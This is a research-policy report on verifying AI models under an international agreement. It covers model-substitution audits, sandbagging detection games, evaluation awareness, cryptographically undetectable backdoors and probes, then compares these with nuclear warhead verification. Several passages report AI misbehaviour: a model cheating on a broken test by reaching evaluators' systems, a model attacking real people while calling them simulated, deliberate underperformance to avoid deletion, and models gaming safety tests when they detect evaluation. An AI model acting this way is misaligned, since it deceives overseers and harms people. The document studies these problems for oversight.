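In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 services that offered Meta's Llama models and flagged 11 because their answers differed from those of Meta's published weights. Some differed more than a different model's answers would have. Bruckner's 2026 study compared 34 pairs of providers that claimed to serve the same model. In ten pairs, the providers' answers differed more than those of the most similar 5% of pairs of different models. Bruckner also found that Palmyra X5, which its vendor markets as its own model, gave answers indistinguishable from those of an open Qwen model. Bruckner presents these results as statistical deviations, not accusations, because updates or permitted rounding could explain many of them.

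"Shadow" services, which resell access to models such as GPT-5 in places where the developer doesn't offer it, have the highest failure rate. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identified 17 of these services and found that 187 academic papers had relied on them. The team audited 24 model offerings from three of the services with LLMmap, a tool that uses a model's answers to a set of crafted questions to find the closest match in its library. Eleven of the 24 (46%) matched a different model from the one being sold.

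Zhang and colleagues also measured the error rates of two methods, using six test services whose real models they knew:

| Method | Honest services flagged | Substitutions missed |
|---|---|---|
| LLMmap | 3% | 5% |
| Model equality testing | 4.67% | 18.67% |

A test with a 3% false-alarm rate would flag about one of 24 honest offerings. At the 20% rate that Wang and colleagues found for their adapted version with changed system prompts, it would flag about five. Eleven were flagged, which is too many for false alarms alone to explain, so some of these offerings were very probably not what the seller claimed.

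The evidence about which models the services actually ran is weaker. LLMmap matched "GPT-5" from two of the services to GLM-4-9B, a small open model. But both scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the real GPT-5 on a hard mathematics test, and a model that small should have done far worse. GLM-4-9B may have been the closest entry in LLMmap's library to a model the library didn't contain, or to GPT-5 with unusual settings.

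A service can also pass an identity check and still perform much worse than the official version. All three services' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the real model, but they answered only about 37% of a set of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 84% for Google's own service. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers were running the real model but had cut back its reasoning to save money.

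### Why most flags can be wrong

Even with an error rate of 7.3%, most flags can be wrong if few services are dishonest. Suppose State B checks 1,000 services and 10 of them have substituted another model. With both error rates at 7.3%, the test catches about 9 of the 10 but also flags about 72 of the 990 honest ones, so only about one flag in nine is correct.

If 450 of the 1,000 were dishonest, roughly the failure rate among the shadow services, the same test would correctly flag 417 and wrongly flag 40, so about nine in ten flags would be right. A flag on a shadow reseller is therefore much more likely to be right than the same flag on a reputable company.

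Testing again can help a great deal. State B could require a service to fail two or three tests before treating it as suspicious. But the benefit depends on whether the errors are independent. The last two columns of this table assume that half of the 72 false flags come from something permanent, such as an unusual system prompt, so those 36 services fail every time:

| Tests failed | Substitutes caught, of 10 | Honest services flagged, independent errors | Flags that are right | Honest services flagged, half the errors permanent | Flags that are right |
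|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 9.3 | 72 | 11% | 72 | 11% |
| Two in a row | 8.6 | 5 | 62% | 37 | 19% |
| Three in a row | 8.0 | 0.4 | 95% | 36 | 18% |

Three tests are nearly enough for a confident accusation if their errors are independent, though they miss one more substitute. The third test doesn't help if the errors are permanent.

The evidence suggests that the errors are far from independent. Wang and colleagues' wrong flags came from system prompts that an honest provider might use for months, so repeating the test could repeat the error. Bruckner's results show a similar pattern when the tester adds new questions instead. The error rate was 23.3% with one question in one language, 10.6% with eight, 9.5% with sixteen and 7.3% with all forty. If the errors had been independent, a simple majority vote over 39 questions would have been wrong less than 0.1% of the time. This is probably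 because some models resemble each other in almost everything the questions measure, so more questions of the same kind don't distinguish them.

After a test raises a flag, State B would learn more from a different kind of evidence than from repeating the test. It could count tokens to look for a hidden prompt, ask the provider for its settings and redo the comparison with them, or run the tool test.

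### Related model or exact version?

Fingerprints and equality tests also serve different purposes. Zhu and colleagues point out that developers of fingerprints usually want them to survive fine-tuning, so that a company can recognise its model after someone else has modified it. An auditor checking whether a service runs exactly the declared model instead needs a test that detects any change.

A durable fingerprint therefore has the same limit as a lineage test on the weights. It would still match after someone trained away M's refusals, so it can help show that a dangerous model derives from M, but not that State A is still serving the version the examiners approved. An equality test might flag the retraining, but it might also flag a harmless bug fix.

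Even for claims about descent, answers are a poor substitute for weights. In Shao and colleagues' benchmark, the best method that used only answers recognised 36.6% of derivatives at a 1% false-alarm rate, with 200 queries per model. REEF, which looks inside the models, recognised nearly twice as many. Heavy retraining can also hide a model's ancestry. Nvidia built one of its Nemotron models from Llama 3.3, but in Bruckner's study that model's answers were closer to those of Qwen models than to those of any Llama.

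### Where this evidence is useful

Nearly all of these methods need a trusted reference. Commercial tests use the developer's own service, which works because they are checking resellers. An agreement would have to check the developer or its government, so comparing State A's resellers with State A's official service would leave the official service unchecked. The examiners could use their recorded answers as the reference instead, but only while the settings stayed the same. A determined provider can also imitate another model's fingerprint, as *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (2026) notes, so an important match needs to be confirmed by checking the weights.

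Answers alone are therefore unsuitable as proof that State A is keeping its promise. A state needs much better odds than one flag in nine to accuse another of breaking a treaty. If it clears the other state because of a match, it is relying on evidence that the other state could have arranged. These tests also can't check models that State A doesn't offer to the public.

Tests that rely on answers alone are much better at producing leads than at proving which model is running. State B could check every public AI service in State A each day for a few dollars, without permission and without learning any secrets. If a service's answers suddenly changed and no new manifest explained the change, State B would have good reason to ask for a recomputation of that day's traffic.

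Secret questions are also useful for detecting leaked and copied models. If M's weights leaked and a company in a third country began selling access to them, State A and State B would both want to know. State A holds the secret questions and would have no reason to hide a match. Several correct replies would be strong evidence that the company was running M or a model derived from it, and would justify asking that country's government to inspect the servers.

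## What do evaluations and audits prove about how a model behaves?

Even when State B is satisfied that State A is serving M, it relies on the examiners who tested M to tell it whether M would help someone make a biological weapon, so it needs to know how much their results prove.

### Capability, tendency and safeguards

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, such as whether it can find the mistake in a laboratory protocol. A tendency evaluation measures what a model does when it has a choice, such as whether it cheats when a task is too hard. A safeguard evaluation measures how hard it is for a user to get forbidden help from the whole deployed system, including its filters.

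A model can do well on one of these and badly on another. M might know a great deal about pathogens, refuse almost every question about them, and still answer a user who keeps rephrasing the request. To measure the knowledge separately, examiners need a version of M that doesn't refuse, because refusal and ignorance can produce the same score.

| Evaluation | What a bad result proves | What a good result shows |
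|---|---|---|
| Capability | M did the dangerous task, so it can | M didn't do it with the methods the examiners tried |
| Tendency | M misbehaves in at least some situations | M behaved well in the situations the examiners set up |
| Safeguards | A user can get past them | These testers couldn't get past them in the time they had |

State A's promise that M is harmless depends on the last column, where the evidence is weaker.

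Examiners also need to check worrying results by reading what the model did before they count a success. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) monitors its capability tests for cheating. It once misconfigured a cybersecurity test, making it impossible to solve, and the model tried to cheat by running code on an outside service to reach the institute's own systems. If that had worked, a high score would have been evidence of a worrying ability, but not the one the test was meant to measure.

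In another AISI cybersecurity test, in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated. State B should do the same, since otherwise State A could dismiss any bad result by saying that M thought it was only a test.

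### Why a ceiling is harder to verify than a capability

A model's test results depend on how hard the examiners try to bring out its abilities. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a study by AISI, Anthropic and the research group FAR.AI, uses the word "elicitation" for techniques that aim to recover a model's true level of capability. Examiners can write clearer instructions, allow more attempts, supply tools or fine-tune the model on worked examples.

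Suppose an agreement forbids any model that can solve more than 30% of a set of laboratory problems. Suppose also that M solves 12% when examiners simply ask it to, 24% when they give it a search tool and ten attempts at each problem, and 41% after they fine-tune it on a few correct solutions. Examiners who stopped after the second step would have reported that M complied.

Evaluators can prove that M can do something by finding one method that works, but to prove that it can't, they would have to rule out every prompt, tool and training method, including those that nobody has invented yet. An elicited score is therefore a lower limit on M's capability. The score can also go out of date while the weights stay the same, because somebody may find a better way to use them.

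An agreement can still set a ceiling on M's score if it defines how much effort examiners put into raising it. The parties could agree that examiners with the weights, a fixed amount of computing and a named set of techniques must be unable to raise the score above 30%. A rival's experts could repeat that test. The limit should leave a margin below the level that worries the negotiators, and the examiners should test M again when elicitation techniques improve.

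The right amount of effort depends on whom the agreement is meant to stop. Members of the public who use M through a website can't fine-tune the weights unless State A offers that service, so 24% might be the relevant figure for them. State A can fine-tune M whenever it likes, and so could anyone who stole it. If the agreement is meant to limit the capabilities available to State A, the relevant figure is 41%.

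### When the test differs from real use

Examiners usually write their own test questions or have a model write them. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, note that such prompts can be narrow, unrepresentative or recognisable as tests. The sampling rule used for recomputation, under which 300 clean checks mean that at most about 1% of the traffic is bad, also assumes the checks are a random sample of real traffic. If M gives 300 good answers to invented questions, State B therefore can't conclude that at least 99% of M's answers to the public are good.

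OpenAI has tried using real conversations instead. The method in *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* (2026) takes conversations that users had with a recent model, with identifying details removed, and replays them with the new model before its release.

An agreement could adapt this, because the network taps and the sealed room would already give examiners a random sample of real questions that State A couldn't alter. Examiners could run each new version of M on these questions inside the room and screen its answers. The sampling rule would then apply to ordinary use, but not to uses that people take up only after the new version is available.

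### Can auditors detect sandbagging?

A model may also do badly on purpose, which is called sandbagging. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes a model that worked out all the correct answers and then submitted a failing score to avoid deletion, although nobody had told it to preserve itself. Under an agreement, State A would also have a reason to train M to fail.

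Taylor and colleagues ran a game to test whether auditors could detect sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. One team prepared five models. Two of them sandbagged, scoring at least ten percentage points lower on some test unless the prompt contained a password. The other three performed normally. To mislead the auditors, the team could also give any of the models odd habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives.

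The auditors, a team of three or four, first had 160 person-hours, in which they read transcripts, tried different prompts and used probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's activations. They classified one of the five models correctly, missing one that was sandbagging and wrongly flagging all three that were not. They then had another 80 hours and permission to train the models. They found the sandbagging model they had missed, but still classified only two of the five correctly, the same score they would have got by flagging all five.

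The training worked much better than you would guess from the auditors' verdicts. Training on a single correct worked example from the test restored both sandbagging models to full performance. The auditors had trouble because models that weren't sandbagging sometimes improved too, so improvement alone didn't show sandbagging.

This is more encouraging for an agreement than the final score, because State B needs to know how capable M is and can learn this without proving that anyone cheated. If examiners always fine-tune M on correct examples and use the higher score, State A gains nothing from this kind of sandbagging.

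However, worked examples from other tests, on which the models weren't sandbagging, did not restore performance. To measure M's ability to help with biological weapons, examiners might therefore need correct answers to the dangerous questions, and each state would worry about the other having them. Correct examples may not exist for tasks that no examiner can do.

Taylor and colleagues also warn that models with passwords may be easier to restore than models that sandbag without being trained to. They tested only tasks with clear right answers, and they could not estimate an error rate from ten models (including five from a practice game) and one team of auditors. But their set-up, in which a developer trains a model to mislead its evaluators, is closer to State B's problem than to that of a company checking its own model.

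### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is, or may be, testing it. In December 2026, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported on the institute's pre-release tests of frontier models. In one of those tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases whether it was being evaluated, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem.

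The 96% doesn't mean that Mythos 5.2 changed its behaviour in 96% of cases, because a model can consider whether it is being tested and dismiss the idea, or conclude that it is and act the same way regardless. Anthropic's own audits come closer to measuring the effect. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains that the company used interpretability tools, which analyse a model's internal activity, and had a judge score each transcript. The judge found that in 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, the model treated the situation as a test and this shaped a real choice, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. But cheema found little or no estimate in Anthropic's report of whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much.

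State B needs that estimate, and one small experiment suggests that telling a model it is being tested can change its behaviour a lot. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a task that tempted Claude Fable 5.2 to take a forbidden shortcut. The model took it in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line made almost no difference (57% and 53%). The work took a couple of days, this comparison covers only one task, and peralice calls the work very tentative. If the pattern held more widely, examiners could report a rate of 7% for a model that takes the shortcut about five times as often when it isn't told it is being tested.

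A larger comparison, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), found a gap in the opposite direction. It compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar real work, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was under evaluation made no significant difference. Correct and misleading descriptions of what the test was about shifted the results substantially in opposite directions.

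These findings are compatible, because the line peralice added also gave away part of the test's purpose by stating that the benchmark measured behaviour. For examiners, hiding a test's purpose may therefore matter more than hiding that it is a test. This is difficult under an agreement, because State A has to know which properties the examiners are checking, even if it doesn't see their questions.

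Reading a model's reasoning isn't a reliable way to detect evaluation awareness. IAPS cites AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified them 72% of the time and disclosed this in 11% of interactions. Anthropic also reports that Mythos 5 doesn't always put such awareness into words.

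Examiners who can work with a model's activations have a better method, called steering, in which they weaken the model's internal representation of being tested and see whether its behaviour changes. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports that removing evaluation awareness increased covert harmful behaviour and adding it reduced that behaviour. The difference between results with and without steering roughly indicates how far examiners can trust the ordinary result.

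The problem affects both sides of any US–China agreement. The South China Morning Post article *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level in a few months.

### Behaviour that only a trigger reveals

A model can also have a backdoor, which means it behaves well on every input except those that contain a particular trigger. Random testing has almost no chance of finding a backdoor. If the trigger is a certain ten-digit number, and examiners try a million prompts that each contain a random ten-digit number, their chance of hitting it is about one in 10,000.

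Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that some backdoors would also evade much more sophisticated testing. Their two main results are about classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories.

The first result applies to any classifier. Whoever trains it can add a backdoor that only the holder of a secret key can use. Someone without the key who can query both the original and the altered classifier has no practical way to find even one input on which they differ. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, and finding such an input would amount to forging a signature. The result covers only testers who query the classifier. An inspector who could read its code and weights might notice the backdoor.

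The second result applies even to inspectors who have the complete model and its training data, but only for some simple types of network. These networks use layers of random numbers, and the dishonest trainer replaces those numbers with others that look just as random to anyone without the key. The proof assumes that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any practical computer to solve. Because the backdoor depends on replacing the random numbers, State A could not plant one this way if both states generated the numbers jointly, as they would for the gateway, and State B confirmed that the training used them.

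*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan, 2024) showed that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it. The method works if the correct answers follow a sufficiently simple mathematical pattern, because the defender can then work out the right answer to one question from the model's answers to other, randomised questions. Open-ended conversation has no such pattern. *Unelicitable Backdoors in Language Models via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits* (Draguns, Gritsevskiy and colleagues, 2024) presented backdoors built for the type of network that current language models use, and found that defenders could not trigger them even with full access to the weights.

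If the assumptions hold, no question-and-answer procedure can certify that an arbitrary model is free of a backdoor, though none of this is evidence that M has one. The situation in practice is better than this worst case. Taylor, who led the sandbagging study, said in 2026, as a personal view, that auditors can usually find hidden goals that developers have designed into today's models, as long as the model is aware of them. In the same comment, Taylor listed reasons why this may get harder, mainly that models are becoming more capable of subverting oversight.

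### What more access buys

Examiners can do more than ask questions if State A lets them.

| Access | What examiners gain | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers | Proof of any bad behaviour they manage to produce | How M behaves in other situations |
| Activations | Signs of deception or test recognition that don't appear in M's text | Whether the signs are reliable if State A trained M to mislead them |
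| Weights, with permission to train | Much stronger elicitation, and tests of M without its filters | Whether M has a well-hidden trigger |
| Training records | How M came to behave as it does, and what its training rewarded | Whether the records are complete |
| Staff interviews and a desk on site | How the developer uses M internally, and problems that arose before the final version | Anything the staff don't know or won't say |

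The evidence that examining activations helps is fairly strong when nobody is trying to defeat the method. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, cite a study in which probes caught 95–99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. In the sandbagging game, probes correctly indicated deception in one model and worked better than reading transcripts. But the odd habits that the other team had trained into the models also triggered the probes. An agreement would have to assume that State A might do something similar, so State B shouldn't expect the error rate measured in a cooperative laboratory.

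Access to the weights doesn't require State A to give them away, as Pour Demain's trial inside trusted execution environments showed.

The timing of outside tests matters as much as their depth. Outside testers have often received only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught that year's incident involving the model-sharing site Hugging Face, because the incident arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests models for deception, wants outside evaluators to have the same access as employees. It points out that some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, and that many depend on the company's procedures as well as on the model.

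The research organisations Apollo Research and Transluce each announced a trial of this arrangement in November 2026. Six people from Apollo are to spend four months inside OpenAI, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026). They will examine whether training gives models an incentive to subvert human control, whether tests can bring out such behaviour, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it. Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project in which Transluce staff will work on site, reviewing the quality of OpenAI's own alignment evaluations.

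Companies grant this access voluntarily and can withhold it. In September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to AISI. Jones (2026) reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that this was the first time the company had bypassed the institute. An agreement would have to make access mandatory and provide examiners whom both states accept, since State A is unlikely to let State B's officials work in its leading laboratory.

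### Assurance levels and treaty-grade verification

Two audits can reach the same conclusion with very different amounts of support. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | What the auditors do | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Assess a particular system, relying heavily on information from the company | The best current practice, and the proposed baseline for frontier AI |
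| AAL-2 | See more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and look at risks across the company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Take fewer of the company's claims for granted and check more of its systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Rule out materially significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

In this scheme, "treaty-grade" verification means AAL-4. The word "materially" limits the claim to deception that would affect the audit's conclusions, so auditors would not have to show that everything they were told was true. State B needs this level because it can't assume that State A is honest. At AAL-1, a company that lies consistently could still receive a good report.

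Better tests of M would not be enough to reach AAL-4, because ruling out deception also requires evidence of identity and completeness. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to see how a company allocates its computing, as well as its model internals, training processes and governance records.

Brundage and colleagues judge the top two levels infeasible for technical and organisational reasons, and they call for research and pilot projects to change that. An agreement signed before those projects succeed would have to rely on audits that trust the developer on some points. Its text should list those points so that State B can look for other evidence on each.

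### Can behavioural evidence support a treaty?

Seth and Sankarapu think that governments are already relying on evaluations to prove more than they can. They argue that a model with no hidden objective and a model that conceals one throughout the evaluation produce the same record of good behaviour, so the record can't show which model the examiners tested. More tests of the same kind don't help if the model with the hidden objective recognises those too.

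They call a safety claim "fragile" if an independent party can't reproduce the check, or if the evidence is of a kind that couldn't support the claim. A fragile claim may still be true. They also define an "audit gap" as the difference between the access needed to produce the evidence a rule requires and the access independent examiners can actually get. They looked for this gap in 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks, and found it in all seven that they examined most closely. They checked only four of the 21 against the original legal text, and they acknowledge that judging what access examiners ought to have is partly a matter of opinion.

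The paper makes a narrower claim than its title suggests. It says behavioural tests can show that a capability exists and can support limited claims about bias, robustness and narrow capabilities. It rejects using them to show that a model has no hidden objectives, doesn't deceive, or lacks catastrophic capabilities. The boundary between a narrow limit on capability and a limit on catastrophic capability isn't obvious. For example, a cap on M's score in a set of biology problems could count as either.

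As a remedy, they propose a pilot in which a developer makes a specific claim, for example that its model reliably refuses to give detailed help with making biological weapons. The developer backs it with ordinary test results and three kinds of internal evidence:

- a probe that predicts from the model's activations whether a request falls under the claim
- an experiment that disables parts of the model to find which ones produce the refusals
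- a comparison showing that this internal pattern appeared during safety training

Examiners then reproduce all three in a trusted execution environment, using thresholds set in advance and a fixed computing budget, and publish the outcome even if they fail. Seth and Sankarapu thought the first two would be practical for models of 7 to 70 billion parameters but that protected hardware couldn't yet handle much larger ones without a prohibitive slowdown. Pour Demain's trial, on a model ten times that size, suggests they were too pessimistic about the hardware.

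One objection to the whole argument is that agreements are about behaviour. State B doesn't mind what happens inside M as long as M doesn't help anyone with a biological weapon. Aircraft and medical devices also reach the market on the basis of tests and a documented safety argument. Seth and Sankarapu answer that engineers understand how aircraft fail, and that physics limits what an aircraft can do, whereas nobody has comparable knowledge of frontier models.

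The reply is stronger for an agreement than for an ordinary safety test before release, because State B could sample what M actually does. If the taps record every conversation and examiners screen a random selection, they don't have to infer real behaviour from test behaviour. The sample would reveal a model that behaves well only in tests, provided it misbehaved often enough. Sampling is therefore good evidence of whether a promise such as "fewer than one answer in a thousand gives forbidden help" is being kept.

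Good behaviour in sampled traffic is poor evidence about rare or future events. A model that would sabotage its operators only in a war produces no suspicious traffic in peacetime, and a backdoor used once a year will almost certainly not appear in the sample. For these cases, Seth and Sankarapu are right that good behaviour so far proves very little.

There is evidence that deeper access to a model narrows the problem. Fine-tuning restored the scores of the sandbagging models, steering can show whether a model behaves differently when it classifies a situation as a likely test, and probes detect many deceptive answers. But the argument about identical records also applies to internal evidence. If State A trained M to produce reassuring activations, the probes would give the same results for M as for an honest model. Seth and Sankarapu regard this as the strongest objection to their proposal.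 They respond that three independent kinds of evidence are harder to fake than one, which is reasonable but isn't proof. The 2022 backdoor theorem shows that, for some kinds of model, even complete access can fail to reveal a backdoor.

They also say that if their pilot doesn't work, governments should ask developers to prove less. An agreement between rivals would do better to start with these smaller demands. State A and State B could verify that examiners with stated access and a stated budget failed to raise M's score above a limit, or that a random sample of real answers contained no forbidden help. They have no known way to verify that M has no hidden objective. If an agreement required this, each side could accuse the other of breaking it, and no test could settle the dispute.

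## How did nuclear inspectors choose between matching an item and measuring its properties?

Nuclear arms control involves a similar choice between checking identity and checking behaviour. Suppose State A agrees to dismantle 500 warheads and presents a sealed container to State B's inspectors. The inspectors must confirm that it holds a warhead, but they can't look inside because State A keeps the design secret. They could compare the object with a known warhead, much as they could compare a model file's hash with the one on record. Or they could check for properties that a warhead must have, which is closer to evaluating a model's behaviour.

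Treaties between the United States and Russia have mostly avoided this problem. *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament* explains that inspectors count missiles, submarines and bombers and infer the number of warheads from those counts. This works for deployed weapons but would miss warheads in storage, so weapons laboratories have spent about four decades developing instruments for a future treaty.

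### Matching a warhead to a template

Plutonium and uranium emit gamma rays, a penetrating radiation whose energies differ by isotope. In the template approach, an instrument records the radiation from a reference warhead and compares the radiation from later items with that record. This comparison doesn't require determining how much plutonium an item contains or how its parts fit together.

Seager, Mitchell and colleagues (2001), in *Trusted Radiation Identification System*, describe one such instrument, TRIS, from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States. It grew out of equipment that Pantex, an American weapons plant, had used since 1994 to confirm the identity of its own stored plutonium components. TRIS works in four steps:

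1. It measures the background radiation and calibrates itself against a built-in thorium source.
2. It measures the reference item, sorts the gamma rays into 17 energy groups and subtracts the background. The 17 results and their uncertainties form the template.
3. It signs the template digitally, so that nobody can replace it unnoticed.
4. It measures the item under inspection in the same way and compares the two sets of numbers.

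The score is roughly the average, over the 17 groups, of

(measured − template)² / uncertainty²

and TRIS reports a match if this is below 4. For example, if the template has 900 counts in one group, the new measurement has 960 and the combined uncertainty is 30, that group contributes (60/30)² = 4. The designers also widened the uncertainties to allow for normal variation between items of the same type. A template match is therefore statistical, like the recomputation of a model's answers, and much less exact than a hash.

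Other materials in a weapon easily absorb the weak gamma rays from uranium-235. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's NMIS instrument can instead direct radiation at the object and record the response. In a blind test, it correctly distinguished 16 types of weapon and component.

The main weakness of matching is that it depends on a genuine reference item. If State A supplies a fake as the reference, later copies of that fake will match it. Yan and Glaser suggest that inspectors choose the reference, often called the "golden warhead", at random from warheads on deployed missiles or in the arsenal. To cheat, State A would then have to keep fakes on missiles it relies on for its defence.

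### Measuring agreed attributes

In the attribute approach, the two sides agree on a few properties and a threshold for each, so they need no reference item. AVNG, an instrument that a Russian weapons laboratory built with American support, checks whether an object contains plutonium, whether there is more than 2 kilograms of it, and whether the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 is below 0.1, as it is in weapons material.

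But three kilograms of weapons plutonium in a can would pass all three checks even if it had never been part of a warhead. Inspectors might then record the destruction of a warhead that State A still had. A template comparison could reveal the substitution, because the radiation that reaches the detector also depends on the materials around the plutonium. The parties could add more attributes, such as the plutonium's age or symmetry, but Yan and Glaser found no broad agreement on attributes that relate to a weapon's geometry. The surrounding materials also complicate the measurements. *Measurement Techniques for Warhead Authentication with Attributes* (Göttsche and Kirchner, 2014) assessed how well the available instruments can characterise an item whose layout the inspectors don't fully know.

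| System | Developer | Approach | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIVET (1988–1991) | Brookhaven, US | Template | Gamma rays, at high resolution |
| TRIS (1999–2001) | Sandia, US | Template | Gamma rays, in 17 energy groups |
| NMIS (from 1984) | Oak Ridge, US | Template | Gamma rays and neutrons, with or without an outside source |
| TRADS (2000) | Sandia, US | Attribute | Weapons plutonium and highly enriched uranium |
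| AMS/IB (2000) | Three US laboratories | Attribute | Six properties of plutonium |
| AVNG (shown in 2009) | Russia, with US laboratories | Attribute | Presence, mass and isotopes of plutonium |
| UK–Norway Initiative | UK and Norway | Attribute | Presence and isotopes, tested on cobalt and sodium stand-ins |
| INPC system (2011) | China | Attribute | Six properties of plutonium |

Experts generally consider templates harder to cheat than attributes. Yan and Glaser report a broad consensus that templates suit a regime that covers many items of the same type, while attributes suit a regime that covers different types with some shared features.

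In practice, the choice depended more on protecting secrets than on resisting cheating. A template is a stored record of a secret object, and in the 1990s the United States and Russia could not agree on how to protect it, so most of the research moved to attributes. The main forum for this work was the Trilateral Initiative, in which the two countries and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) looked for a way to inspect material from dismantled weapons. Nicholas, Gosnell and colleagues (1998), the American technical team, recommended instruments to measure attributes that were not themselves secret. The measurements would show that material was consistent with its declaration, but not that it came from a particular warhead.

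Russia eventually decided that its new storage site at Mayak would hold only plutonium it had already converted into unclassified forms. According to Yan and Glaser, nobody can now verify whether that plutonium came from warheads. No treaty has yet used either approach on warheads, and governments are still rehearsing them. A workshop in VCDNP's *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (2026) included a tabletop exercise on the subject.

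### The information barrier

Both approaches measure things that State A wants to keep secret, so both need an information barrier, a system that processes the measurement and shows the inspectors only a pass or a fail.

TRIS has two computers in a welded steel case, with a steel plate between them. The "red" computer handles the secret data, and the "black" one runs the inspectors' small display. Once a measurement has begun, the computers can exchange only numbered codes, each standing for a fixed message. A scanner checks the case for holes and identifies it by the random crystal patterns in its welds. Inspectors check the software by entering a key of their choice and comparing the resulting hash with one from an identical machine that they know to be sound.

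State A worries that the box will leak secrets, while State B worries that it will show "pass" for a fake. Seager and colleagues give priority to protecting the secrets, so the host country has to supply the equipment and the inspectors have to trust a machine that their rival provided. Under earlier treaties, inspectors brought their own radiation detectors.

Checking a machine's software isn't enough, because its hardware can also have hidden functions. In *Next Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System (NG-TRIS)*, Weber, Strother and colleagues reported faults in the first TRIS. The component that digitised the detector's signal sat outside the protected case, and a programmable chip inside held data that the software check didn't cover. Sandia completed a second version in 2011, and Hamel, Hammon and colleagues (2024) presented a third in *Third Generation Trusted Radiation Identification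 System (3G-TRIS)*. American engineers working on attribute measurement tried buying ordinary commercial parts "blind" and choosing among them at random, so that nobody could know in advance which parts to rig.

Joint development did not remove the problem either. According to Smith and MacArthur's *AVNG* (2019), the United States, Russia and the IAEA all helped with the initial design of that instrument, and the United States paid for the final version. Russian engineers demonstrated it in 2009, seven years after the Trilateral Initiative had ended. Yan and Glaser still describe hidden trapdoors and unknown leaks as serious obstacles to adopting any such system. Padilla's *Disarmament Verification Via Intrinsically Safeguarded Information* also identifies the barrier's electronics, rather than the radiation measurement, as the main difficulty.

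Some physicists have therefore tried to avoid using electronics. In a method from Princeton University, neutrons pass through the warhead into simple detectors that State A has preloaded with the "negative" of the expected image. Suppose a genuine warhead lets 300 neutrons through at one point and 800 at another. State A preloads those detectors with 700 and 200 counts, so both finish at 1,000. A genuine warhead gives a flat, uninformative result, while a fake leaves a visible pattern. Inspectors can guard against false preloads by randomly choosing which set of detectors to use on the reference warhead and which to use on the inspected item. The Federation of American Scientists' *Seeking Verifiable Destruction of Nuclear Warheads* describes another proposal, which protects the image with a physical form of hash that needs no electronics or software.

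A much simpler barrier worked under New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia. The host opened the front of a missile but put a soft cover over the warheads, so inspectors could count them without seeing their shape. Both sides could completely understand a cloth cover, which nobody has managed with a computer. This is a good reason to prefer AI verification designs in which each state relies on its own processors and the shared parts are as simple as a light splitter.

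### Watching the gates at Votkinsk and Magna

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned a class of American and Soviet missiles. The Soviet factory at Votkinsk had made one of them, the SS-20, and went on making the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. The United States needed to know that no SS-20 was leaving the factory in an SS-25's railcar.

The solution was portal monitoring. Each side could keep up to 30 inspectors at one of the other's plants around the clock, according to the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA). The Americans went to Votkinsk and the Soviets to Magna, Utah, where the Hercules company had made motors for the banned Pershing II missile.

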